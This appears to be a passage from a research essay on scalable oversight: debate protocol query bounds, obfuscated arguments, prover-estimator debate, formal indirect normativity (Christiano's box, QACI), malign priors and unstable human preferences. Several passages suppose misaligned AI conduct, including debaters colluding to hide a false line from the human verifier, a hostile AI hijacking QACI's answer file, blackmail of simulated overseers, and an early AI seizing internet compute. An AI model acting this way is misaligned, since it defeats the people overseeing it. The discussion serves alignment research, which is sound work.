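When K stays fixed as tasks grow, the number of human answers also stays constant, but it can be large. The protocol sets d = 150K and has the verifier draw 192 × d² × ln 100 answers to the disputed question. For K = 1, this is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million answers. At thirty seconds each, they would take one person about eighty years of full-time work. For K = 10, the number is about two billion. Much of this comes from the proof being cautious. A standard statistical approximation suggests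 that about two million answers would give the precision the proof needs when K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean proof has somewhat different constants, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt. The theorem as stated is useful mainly for showing how the number of answers scales, since with K = 1 the same 19.9 million would be enough for a task with a billion steps or a trillion.

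In the model, each reply from H must be an independent draw, even when the verifier asks the same question millions of times. A surgeon who remembers what she said yesterday does not give an independent answer today, so the natural reading is that the verifier asks many different people. Even their answers may not be independent, because human biases are highly correlated across time and across judges, according to the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on *Computational Complexity Theory*.

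Unlike Shahaf and Amir's fallible human, a random H can be defined without reference to correct answers, because the probability is only the chance that she says "yes". If 60 per cent of surgeons would give the kidney to the younger patient, the right prediction is 0.6, regardless of who ought to get it.

### Why the proofs should relativize

Computer scientists already had ways to check long computations without an opponent. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier, who should accept true claims and almost always reject false ones. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that such proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It would be convenient if an AI could act as the prover and a person as the verifier.

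Shamir's proof depends on turning logic into algebra. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes the product xy, which is 1 only when both are 1. The product also has a value when x is 7, even though 7 is not a truth value, so the verifier can ask for the formula's value at randomly chosen numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who lies about the formula will almost certainly give a wrong value at a random point.

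This method requires looking inside the computation, and nobody can look inside H in the same way. A medical file is a string of zeros and ones, and the surgeon can say whether the patient it describes chose to delay. If some of the digits were 7s, the string would describe no patient and she would have no answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false once the computation can query an arbitrary black box.

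A theorem relativizes if it remains true whatever oracle all the parties can query. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) starts from this view. The reasoning is that the people in an oversight protocol are black boxes to everyone else, who can ask them questions but can't write them down as formulas. The requirement is a rule of thumb, and it matters less where the verifier is a program whose code everyone can read.

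Debate meets this requirement. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed AI debate in 2018, showed that two competing provers with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, whatever the oracle. Every such problem can be written as the question of whether a game has a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move, and so on, after which some condition holds. One debater makes the first player's moves and the other replies. At the end, the verifier checks the condition for the moves they made, asking the oracle where necessary. It never needs the oracle's answer to a meaningless question. The protocol with the transcript relativizes for a similar reason, because the verifier only asks H a question that M would have asked.

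### One prover instead of two

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which tells the truth. The objection about equal abilities is weaker against the 2023 protocol, where the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, provided the honest side can run M and predict H. The objection about incentives is more serious, because if the two systems colluded, the critic could stay silent about a false line and the surgeon would never see it.

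It would be better to do without the critic, but in general this is impossible. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove this for a random oracle, a table of answers filled in at random once and then fixed. Unlike the varying H above, it gives the same answer whenever a query is repeated. For some t-step computations that consult such an oracle, a verifier working with a single prover cannot check the result with a number of queries that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the two exchange many messages, and even if a cheating prover has limited computing power. Without the oracle, a verifier can check a t-step computation in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of t.

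Suppose M asks the surgeon about 10,000 files and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is even. A prover who changes one answer reverses the result. A verifier who checks a hundred files at random will miss the change 99 times out of 100, and must check nearly all of them to be confident of catching it. A critic could name the changed file, leaving the verifier only one answer to check.

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the computation or the oracle. They first require M to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of H's answers change. If 70 per cent of the 10,000 patients chose to delay, computing whether most did is robust, but computing whether an even number did is not. The protocol for robust computations then uses spot checks.

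1. The prover runs M and lists every question to H with its answer. It sends the verifier a short code computed from the list, which commits the prover to the list because finding a different one with the same code is computationally infeasible.
2. The prover uses a standard cryptographic method to show that some list matches the code and that M says "yes" when it gets the answers on that list.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts each question to H.

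If more than a fraction ε of the answers were false, the chance that 2/ε random checks would miss all of them is at most 1/e², or about 14 per cent, and repeating the protocol lowers that chance. A small enough fraction of false answers can't change the output of a robust computation. With ε at 1 per cent, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether M asked ten thousand or ten million. This version relies on cryptography, so it is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Another version is secure against any prover but takes more of the verifier's time, and its number of queries grows with the number of rounds in which M's questions depend on H's earlier answers.

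The case for assuming robustness is that human judgement contains errors, so a conclusion that depends on every answer would be unreliable. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works less well for the contract of 1,000 clauses. Suppose five people judge each clause and all of them approve. M now uses 5,000 answers, but changing three answers about the same clause can still make that clause fail, and the whole contract with it. The largest ε that M can tolerate is therefore 2 in 5,000, and the verifier has to ask 2/ε, or 5,000, questions. It remains an open problem how to make tasks robust in general, and which realistic oversight tasks are already robust.

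The other restriction is on the oracle. If its answers follow a low-degree polynomial, algebra like Shamir's works again, and the verifier needs only one query. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes M's questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at a random point. A database can serve as such an oracle because a standard method extends its entries to a polynomial. But a person can't directly serve as one, because the random point will usually be a question that describes no patient. Of the two results, only the one about robust computations applies to H as she is.

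### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The 2023 debate protocol requires a transcript in which a person could judge every step. An AI system may be unable to produce one. During training it may learn a shortcut that takes a thousand steps, when the version a person could follow takes a million, and writing out the million might take too much computation. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider the objection that some AI reasoning has no human-judgeable version at all. They reply that human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so, on a widely held assumption about computers, one can simulate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But they accept that even this slowdown can make the human version too long to be useful.

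A natural remedy is recursion, in which the proponent writes the short version, the critic disputes one step, and the proponent expands only that step. If each of a thousand steps expands into a thousand smaller ones, the full transcript has a million lines, but this debate needs only two thousand.

Recursion fails when the proponent can break an easy question into hard ones. Suppose x is the product of two enormous secret primes, and the proponent claims that x is prime. Both systems can quickly test that x is not prime, but the test doesn't identify its factors, and no known method can find them in reasonable time. The proponent divides the numbers below x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both systems know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. The critic has to choose an interval, will probably choose one where the claim is true,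 and then loses. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up on its own in experiments with debate.

Brown-Cohen and Irving first explored letting the critic set a test. The critic could multiply two primes it chose, give the product to a fresh copy of the proponent, and show that the copy can't answer the kind of question the proponent claims to have answered about x. But for some hard problems, the critic can't make up a realistic example together with its solution. A reader also asked why the copy couldn't say "I don't know". The reply was that the protocol would need an assumption linking the difficulty of the test to that of the original problem, and that nobody knew how to state one usefully.

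*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) replaces the critic, which had to find the flaw, with an estimator, which gives a probability that each of the prover's subclaims is true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If the direction is right, the prover earns a reward proportional to the size of the error. The debate continues on that subclaim, with larger rewards in each round, until the last round compares the estimate with human judgement.

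Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1 and the reward is small. If the prover uses the same tactic on that subclaim, the next error is about 0.01. The prover no longer benefits from an obfuscated argument, because the prover has to know where the flaw is to gain from it.

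By the general theorem, for any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can hardly tell from the truth. Against that estimator, the prover gains little beyond its reward for answering the original question correctly. However, the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. With q subclaims at each level, the computation it needs grows as 2²ᵠ, which is about a million for ten subclaims and a trillion for twenty.

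An honest prover is sure of its reward only if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims produce even smaller changes in the probability of the conclusion. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims is unstable, because lowering each from certainty to 99 per cent lowers the conclusion to about 90 per cent. A majority vote among eleven independent pieces of evidence is stable, because the same change leaves the chance of a wrong conclusion below one in a billion. A lying prover still can't gain from an unstable argument, but a truthful one may lose. Protecting the estimator against lies therefore means rejecting some correct but unstable arguments.

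Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making arguments stable by voting over several pieces of independent evidence for each claim. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check, so eleven articles that rely on the same flawed trial would count as eleven votes.

The conditions of stability, robustness and a small K each exclude tasks that a single wrong answer can ruin, such as checking a law in which one phrase hands power to its drafter. Among these protocols, only the original debate with an unvarying H can check such a law in one question, and it needs a full transcript that a human can judge.

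### A theorem about every oracle

Suppose the hospital replaces its surgeon with one who always gives the kidney to the richer patient. The debate theorem still holds. The verifier asks her one question, the system that correctly predicts her choices wins, and the result accurately describes her cruel policy. The same is true if H is a table of answers filled in by tossing a coin. A theorem that holds for every oracle can't show that the result is good, and requiring proofs to relativize means that they must hold for every oracle. On this objection, the theory of oversight isn't about human values at all, and calling the oracle "human judgement" is misleading because it suggests otherwise.

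The reply is that the theorem was never meant to supply the values. The online version of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues lists four requirements for outer alignment, which is the task of giving a system the right training signal: debate, guarantees that training explores enough, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Input from the surgeon who favours the rich fails the last requirement, and debate protocols aren't meant to repair it. This fits the reading of alignment as fidelity to somebody's values. A protocol that is faithful to whichever H it is given will be faithful to a good one, so people can work on the protocol while others argue about who H should be.

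The reply rebuts the charge that the theorem is empty, but values still enter at two places besides H's answers. One is M. Somebody has to decide to ask the surgeon whether patients chose to delay, rather than whether they deserve a transplant, and has to decide how to combine her answers. A debate can check that the proponent followed M, but it can't show that M contains the right questions. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify work when nobody can describe the procedure for doing it.

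The other is the debaters' own access to H. The model lets both systems consult her freely, on the assumption that they can predict her answer to any question. If they can, they have already learned her values, at least as far as her answers express them, and debate only gives them a reason to report what they know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems, and ask whether debaters with an approximately correct copy of H would be enough. They also leave open what happens if H herself is wrong about some questions. A system trained on a great deal of human writing may predict her well in ordinary medical cases. But for a new kind of decision that nobody has written about, assuming that it can predict her takes for granted much of what the engineers set out to achieve.

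## The case that the right oracle is a hypothetical human

The debate protocols rely on H as she is today, with her current knowledge and limited time. Some researchers instead define the right answer as the one a person would give in a hypothetical situation, such as after a thousand years of study in a comfortable room. They try to describe that situation exactly enough for a machine to reason about it, without anyone having to build the room or consult a living person.

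Similarly, the phrase "the millionth prime" picks out one number, 15,485,863. People who don't know the number can still understand the phrase, search for the number and get it wrong. "The weight the surgeon would give to a year of waiting, after a thousand years of study" would also pick out a weight that nobody has written down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity.

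The charge of circularity doesn't apply to a hypothetical surgeon, because nobody can question her. A machine has to work out her answer and may get it wrong. The living surgeon may also get it wrong, because what she says on a busy day is now only evidence of what she would say after her thousand years. The condition H(x) = H(x), which was empty before, now compares two different answers. The values still come from a person, but the definition refers to them without stating them, just as "the millionth prime" refers to a number without giving its digits.

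However, "what she would answer" is an ordinary English phrase, without the exact definition that "prime" has in arithmetic. There are two proposals for defining it mathematically.

### Christiano's person in a box

Paul Christiano wanted a goal so precise that a computer with enough time could calculate it. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) builds this goal in three stages.

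1. The person. Nobody can write down the equations of a particular brain. Instead, researchers record what reaches a person and how she responds, and the definition takes the simplest program that fits the record. "Simplest" means, roughly, shortest. Suppose the record holds the surgeon's replies to 10,000 questions. A program could store all the replies and print "0" in response to anything else, but it would grow with every reply. A program that models how she thinks stays about the same length however long the record becomes. The hope is that, with enough data, the shortest program is such a model and responds to new questions as she would.
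2. The surroundings. The definition puts this simulated person in a favourable environment, also written out as mathematics. She has a computer with unlimited power and may take as long as she likes. She can simulate colleagues or build better tools for thinking, because a computation inside a definition costs nothing until somebody tries to run it.
3. The output. When she has finished, her output fixes the AI's utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes.

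The surgeon could write out such a function and leave the AI to maximize it. In Christiano's version, the process probably outputs just one number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The AI's choice can help determine this number, even though a calculation without inputs has only one result, because the surgeon can write a program that works out the history of a world containing the AI, including everything the AI does, and scores that history. If the AI sends kidneys to the richest patients, the result might be 0.2, and if it allocates them well, 0.9. To get a high number, the AI therefore has to act in a way the surgeon would score highly.

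Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that a machine could pursue without caveats and without obviously terrible consequences, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

### QACI: a file, a day and a reply

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, starts from a real event. A computer generates a large file of random data (the "question"), perhaps a gigabyte, and shows it to a user who knows the plan. She thinks for a day (the interval) and sends back a file of her own (the "answer"). An AI starts running only after that, with a goal that depends on what she would have sent back if the question had been different.

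The random data is a label for locating her and contains no information about her values. A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so no other file in the world will match it by accident. Anyone who can find that file in a model of the world has also found the computer, the room and the person reading the screen.

Leake and Persson, who worked on the plan at a research organisation called Orthogonal, published a mathematical version in 2023. Its central device is a pair of functions, which we can call split and join. Let w be a complete state of the world at the moment when the file q is on the user's computer. Then

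split(w) = (q, r) and join(q, r) = w,

where r is everything in the world except the file. To ask a different question q′ of the same length, replace the file and leave the rest alone:

w′ = join(q′, r).

The state w′ then evolves under the laws of physics, and another pair of functions finds the answer file in the resulting future. For the opening query, Leake and Persson suggest a text such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the length of the original file. The reply must be a piece of mathematics that scores each action available to the AI. The definition excludes replies that don't parse, and the AI looks for an action with a high expected score.

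A day is not long enough to work out what an AI should do, but the user may reply with a formula that itself contains a query, such as "the answer I would give if the question were the following notes". In that second hypothetical, she reads the notes on the same morning, works for a day, and passes on better notes. A chain of a million queries amounts to about 2,700 years of work, although each query covers only one day. She can also branch the chain, for example by posing fifty versions of a problem in separate queries and using one more query to compare the results.

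Small risks add up over a long chain. If each day has a one-in-a-million chance of being spoiled (a reader of the proposal imagined the user going for a walk and getting hit by a truck), the chance that at least one day is spoiled in a chain of a million is about 63 per cent. Leake's remedy was to run each step on a thousand slightly different versions of the question and filter out missing or garbled replies. That works for accidents such as a truck collision or spilt coffee, but less well for another case the reader raised, in which somebody builds a hostile AI during one of the simulated days, and that AI realizes it is in a simulation and writes the answer file itself. Leake conceded that the thousand copies probably wouldn't help there, because the hostile AI could interfere with them too.

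### Finding one person in a model of physics

The shortest program that reproduces the surgeon's record may not be a model of the surgeon. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned that if the universe has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will consist essentially of that description. A detailed model of a brain might take trillions of bits. The laws of physics and the starting state of the universe might take far fewer, and specifying one atom among 10⁸⁰ adds only about 266 bits. Such a program would reproduce her record perfectly, but it could not take a new question as input, because it contains only what actually happened.

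A worse possibility is that the program describes someone simulating the surgeon. An agent with far greater resources could run a copy of the whole experiment, match her record up to the last reply, and then continue it however it liked. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops this worry for the Solomonoff prior, a rule for assigning probabilities that considers every possible program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs generate whole universes, whose inhabitants might work out where others use the prior and arrange for their own universe to influence the result.

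Whether this could happen is disputed. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* is by a reader to whom the argument never made sense. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former sceptic, since partly persuaded, who used to think that if the prior is right to take simulators seriously, then so should we, and there is no attack. That objection does little to help indirect normativity, because even if a forecaster is right to allow for simulators, a definition that returns a simulator's answer about the kidney has still failed to pick out the surgeon.

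QACI starts with the whole universe and looks for a file inside it. Its supporters argue that a file is easier to identify than a person, or even a diamond, because a string of bits stays the same whatever we learn about the physics of matter. Several conditions on split and join are meant to keep the search from finding the wrong thing. Leake and Persson give more weight to simple functions that run quickly. A function could contain the file and return it for any world, but random data doesn't compress, so that function would be about eight billion bits long. The definition also favors the earliest suitable moment, so that nobody can redirect the search by copying the file later, and favors altered worlds that share as much of their past as possible with the real one. To help the AI work out which universe it is in, QACI gives it two enormous bodies of data, one produced before the question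 and one after, which might include the AI's own code and a copy of Wikipedia.

None of this is a proof. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes an earlier version, in which the splitting procedure is expected to return garbage in the immense majority of other worlds, and the hope is that the few successes will outweigh the noise. A reader objected that in a large enough multiverse, someone is faking the entire scene for every possible file. Leake wasn't confident of an answer but suggested a cryptographic key. The 2023 version therefore attaches a signature to each answer, using a function that people can compute but the AI can't, perhaps because it requires a quantum computer and the AI has only an ordinary one. Leake and Persson leave open how to check formally that the AI isn't computing the function in some other way.

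### Whether the machine could influence the person

Readers of Christiano's early work on the idea asked whether an AI could influence the person whose output its utility depends on, even though she exists only in a definition and it cannot send her a message. Suppose the surgeon uses her unlimited computer to try to predict how the AI will behave under each goal she might give it. Her output then depends on the AI's dispositions, so an AI disposed to behave badly unless she chose an easy goal might get one. One reader thought that this counted strongly against indirect normativity in every form.

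Another replied that the AI controls the hypothetical process only if the process contains the AI, so the program should take no input and should not run the AI inside itself. This commenter distinguished the definition of the utility, which the simulated researchers write, from the value that the definition yields. The AI is supposed to affect the value, because that is what pursuing a goal means, but it must not affect the researchers while they write the definition. The first reader accepted the distinction but doubted that Christiano's researchers would always respect it. Once they understood enough theory, they might decide to simulate the AI to see what it would do with various goals. The protection that isolation provides would then depend on the researchers' judgement, because they are free to end it.

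*An argument against indirect normativity* reported a further objection, which Christiano agreed was serious. The post withheld the details because LessWrong then forbade discussion of the topic, but the replies were largely about blackmail. A distant AI could, for example, commit to doing harm unless the surgeon outputs the goal it prefers, and she could be clever enough to predict this from inside her room. Yudkowsky replied that blackmail threatens any AI that deals with agents capable of credible commitments, however its goal is defined, and that nobody yet knew how to describe a situation in which blackmail no longer benefits the blackmailer. Another commenter said that the simulated researchers can notice the same danger and refuse to bargain until they know how. This is a fair answer for the researchers, but it does not protect the AI outside, which might lose a bargain of its own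 and effectively abandon the definition.

An advantage of QACI is that the user's day is over before the AI starts, so the AI can't flatter or threaten the real person the definition is based on. It also gains nothing by running a biased simulation of her, since its goal refers to the answer she would really have given, and a biased simulation would only give it a wrong estimate of that answer. Threats become possible again at a later stage, where the definition combines the scores from different hypotheses about where the file is. If one of those hypotheses points to a hostile simulator instead of the user, the simulator can influence the combined score. Leake and Persson consider a simple average of the scores, or a bargaining rule that would make threats less effective, and say they are unsure which to use.

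### An answer that nobody can calculate

Christiano's code would have to run for an extremely long time to output its number, and a chain of QACI queries may be just as impractical to compute, so a machine that pursues either goal has to estimate the result.

An estimate can be accurate without the full computation. For n = 1,000,000, the formula n(ln n + ln ln n − 1) puts the millionth prime at 15,441,302, which is about 0.3 per cent too low, and using it doesn't require finding any primes. An AI could likewise be confident that a thousand years of study would not lead the surgeon to recommend killing the patients, without simulating even an hour of it. Christiano hoped that people can already reason about what the process would output, and that a machine as intelligent as people could therefore do so too, if necessary by watching or asking them. On this view, the living surgeon's answers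 are evidence of what the process would output, but they no longer settle the matter.

Theorems limit the error in the estimate of the prime, but not in an estimate of the surgeon. Christiano himself doubted whether an AI could connect the definition to the people around it. The definition is a long piece of mathematics about the shortest program that fits some data. To use human advice, the AI has to notice that this program resembles a person it can see through a camera, and rely on that resemblance far beyond the recorded data.

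Supporters of QACI expect an uncertain AI to be careful, because even before it knows what the user would choose, it can guess that she would strongly dislike widespread damage. One reader was suspicious of this step because, in Leake's story explaining the plan, the early AI takes over the internet to get more computing power while it is still guessing. Another feared the opposite, that an AI which could never be sure it had found the right file would do nothing at all. Either could happen even if the goal were defined perfectly. Leake accepted that the goal might give only "eventual alignment", in which the AI acts well once its estimates are good enough, and hoped for some way to check that they are good enough before anyone launches the AI.

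Estimating the answer instead of calculating it also limits what we can use the definition to prove. If the hospital's system gives the kidney to B, and the surgeon would have chosen A after her thousand years, the system has made a factual error. The 50 pairs of files could reveal errors when the standard was the name the surgeon gave in the spring, but no held-out set of cases can reveal this one.

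### Who furnishes the room

Suppose the surgeon would settle on 1.5 points for each year of waiting if she deliberated in a room stocked with medical journals, but on 3 points if she could also talk there to simulated patients about their years on dialysis. A gets the kidney under the first weight and B gets it under the second, so whoever chooses what goes in the room decides which of them receives it.

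Both proposals answer by letting the person improve her own conditions. Christiano's subject has an unlimited computer, so she can simulate the patients if she thinks of it, or hand the whole task to a wiser group. A QACI user can use her first reply to request a different sequence of questions, and designers could begin with longer intervals or with many people instead of one. This makes the initial choice matter less, but it still matters, because whether she thinks of consulting the patients depends on who she is and what she starts with. One of Christiano's readers remarked that a village fool would fail, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person wouldn't. Readers of QACI asked much the same about a user who keeps only her notes from one day to the next.

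The designers also have to choose what "would" means. A world can be altered in many ways to make a file read differently, and these may lead to different replies. A reader asked whether such counterfactuals were under-defined, and Leake answered that the mathematics would always pick out something, though possibly not what anyone intended. The reader suggested treating the method as uncertain and letting it depend on how people would want the machine to reason. Leake thought accuracy would be enough. But the machine can only be accurate about matters of fact, and which altered world is relevant is partly a matter of choice.

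In QACI, the file contains random noise on the real day. If the user opens it and finds a sentence in English, she therefore knows that she is in the hypothetical, that there will be no next day, and that the AI's goal may depend on what she types. People may not reason normally in that position.

### What became of the two proposals

In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced the organisation with several researchers who intended to work on its plans full-time. They revised QACI at least once. The user originally had to supply a utility function over whole worlds, but now has to supply only scores for the AI's actions, so that a weaker system might do something modest, such as print advice for people to read. *the qaci alignment plan table of contents*, an index meant to track the state of the research, has no notice that the plan was withdrawn. The plan still requires someone to invent an AI that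 reliably pursues whatever formula its builders give it, which several readers thought was the harder half of the problem.

By 2021 Christiano had changed his mind and wanted to define values by what people conclude in the real world, protected by their AI, instead of by what a formally specified person would conclude in a box. One reason was that an AI might be unable to reason about the abstract definition. Another was that people in very strange surroundings might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. Ideally, he wrote, nobody who helps to determine the AI's goal should be able to tell that they are doing so.

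The revision relies on real people, whom the AI can affect, so it gives up the isolation that protected the person in the box. One version has people score the AI's conduct after long deliberation, and multiplies that score by the share of their values that survived each hour along the way. If the AI replaces someone with a compliant robot for even one hour, that hour's factor is zero, and so is the product, however high the later score. In another version, the surgeon considers the people she might be tomorrow, with an honest AI to answer her questions about them, and picks the one she would most trust to decide. That person picks a successor in the same way, and so on, and the AI acts on its prediction of what the last person in the line would want. These people are still hypothetical, since the AI must predict them in futures that may never happen, but each is an ordinary person looking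 one day ahead.

A day is long enough for a person to tell whether she has eaten and whether anyone has hurt her, but too short to reveal that a brilliant ten-second advertisement will lead her, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. Christiano and his colleagues proposed that the AI compare the many futures that look equally good to her today. If she comes to love paperclips in only one of them, the AI should discount that one. They also found a case where this rule fails. Most possible mixtures of gases would slowly drive a person mad, so an AI that compared futures across all possible atmospheres would treat madness as the normal result of reflection and sanity as the effect of tampering with the air.

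## The case that people have no fixed answers to consult

The naive query definition, the debate protocols and Christiano's line of successors differ in who is asked and under what conditions, but they all assume that the person has an answer, or at least fixed odds of giving one, before anybody asks. Many psychologists think that people often form a judgement while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. If that is how the surgeon decides about the kidney, the hospital's system has no function H to match, because her answer doesn't exist until someone asks her.

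### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists call such judgements constructed preferences. In their edited book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic say that people sometimes build a preference from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. Slovic's earlier article of the same title (1995) opens with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. An oracle in complexity theory is like the second umpire, and Shahaf and Amir's fallible human is like the first. Slovic thinks the evidence mostly fits the third.

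Much of that evidence comes from gambling. In a study published in 1973, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered two bets to visitors on the floor of a Las Vegas casino:

- The safe bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 per cent asked a higher price for the long shot. Someone who does this consistently can lose money without playing either bet. If she values the long shot at 12 chips and the safe bet at 8, an experimenter can sell her the long shot for 12, let her swap it for the safe bet she prefers, and buy that back for 8, leaving her 4 chips poorer.

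The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible objections and designed a study to meet them, but the reversals persisted. Later work by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced only a tenth of reversals to circular preferences. In the rest, people ranked the bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them, mostly because they priced the long shot too high to fit their own choices. Asking for a price seems to draw people's attention to the sums of money. Reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of cash.

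The hospital could also ask the surgeon to choose between the two patients, or to give each a score out of 100. The query definition assumes that both methods produce the same name. If they don't, the hospital has to decide which method counts as consulting H. Slovic warns against assuming that choice reveals the true preference and pricing distorts it.

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory in 2007, which holds that people value things by silently asking themselves a series of questions. To value a coffee mug, a person searches her memory for reasons to want the mug and then for reasons to want the money, or the other way round, and whatever she recalls first makes the rest harder to recall. Mug owners typically demand at least twice as much to give up their mug as non-owners need to be offered before they would as soon take cash as a mug. According to query theory,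 this gap arises because owners and non-owners start with different questions. The experimenters could remove the gap by changing the order of the questions, and could produce a similar gap among people who owned nothing. A surgeon who first asks herself how long each patient would live may likewise recall less about what six years of waiting is like.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes alignment research for treating preferences as basic, when people work them out from reasons and values. It models a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options under several separate concepts, such as health or honesty, weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides. This weighing depends on context and can fail. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom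 may think neither is better and yet not think them equally good, but an oracle would still have to name one.

On this account, people have values before anyone asks, but they don't have a stored ranking of every pair of options. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a legal example. American law once held that a landowner controlled all the air above his land. After the aeroplane was invented, the law had to settle whether landowners could forbid flights overhead. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that in 1946. A table of people's earlier opinions about land could not have supplied the answer, because it would not have recorded why they wanted landowners to control the air. Sotala objects to any definition of value that treats the person as a black box, which is how an oracle machine treats H.

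### The same question in different words

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200 of them, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Of 152 people, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. When another 155 people read the same options in terms of deaths, so that the certain programme would let 400 people die, only 22 per cent chose it. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants in 2014 and found the same effect at about half the original size.

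The order of questions also affects people's answers, even when those people are specialists. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Changing the order of the cases shifted the philosophers' judgements about as much as the comparison groups', and changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

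*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such effects in the ratings used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system to produce the responses that people rate highly. In one dataset, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. The dataset contains three pairs of requests that mean the same thing in different words. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Across the three pairs, annotators' two ratings differed by at most 15 points in 71 per cent of cases and by more than 30 points in 17 per cent.

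### The same kidney, twenty times

People also change their answers when the question stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, using choices much like the hospital's. For the larger of two experiments, they recruited 82 people online and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Participants could complete ten sessions in two weeks, each with 60 choices between two fictional patients. The descriptions gave each patient's expected gain in years of life, years of waiting, elderly dependents, future working hours and weight. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize.

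A participant's stability on a pair of patients was the percentage of times she gave her more frequent answer. Average stability was between 99.0 and 99.6 per cent on three easy pairs, and between 85.8 and 87.9 per cent on three hard pairs. In one hard pair, the first patient had a dependent, had waited five years and would gain ten years. The second had waited three years, would gain twenty years and would be able to work longer hours. Participants as a group chose the first patient 53 per cent of the time.

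The lowest possible score on this measure is 50 per cent, and a person who tossed a coin all twenty times would score about 59 on average, so a score of 86 is far from random. Still, only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. On the hard pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and used the weights to score the patients. Participants changed their minds more often when the two patients' scores were close.

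The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session. Two models of the same person matched on about 80 per cent of all pairs of patients, and models of two different people matched on about 73 per cent. This comparison probably understates how consistent each person is, because each single-session model had far less data than the models used to compare different people. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule and fitted session models to them, the models matched only 89 per cent of the time.

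Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed this up with eight features and a larger sample. They analysed 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models of the same person agreed less as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

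People varied widely around that weak average. About 150 participants were relatively stable in both their answers and the models fitted to them, and about 150 were unstable in both. Neural networks trained on a single person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. Predictions for that group also tended to get worse as more questions separated them from the training data.

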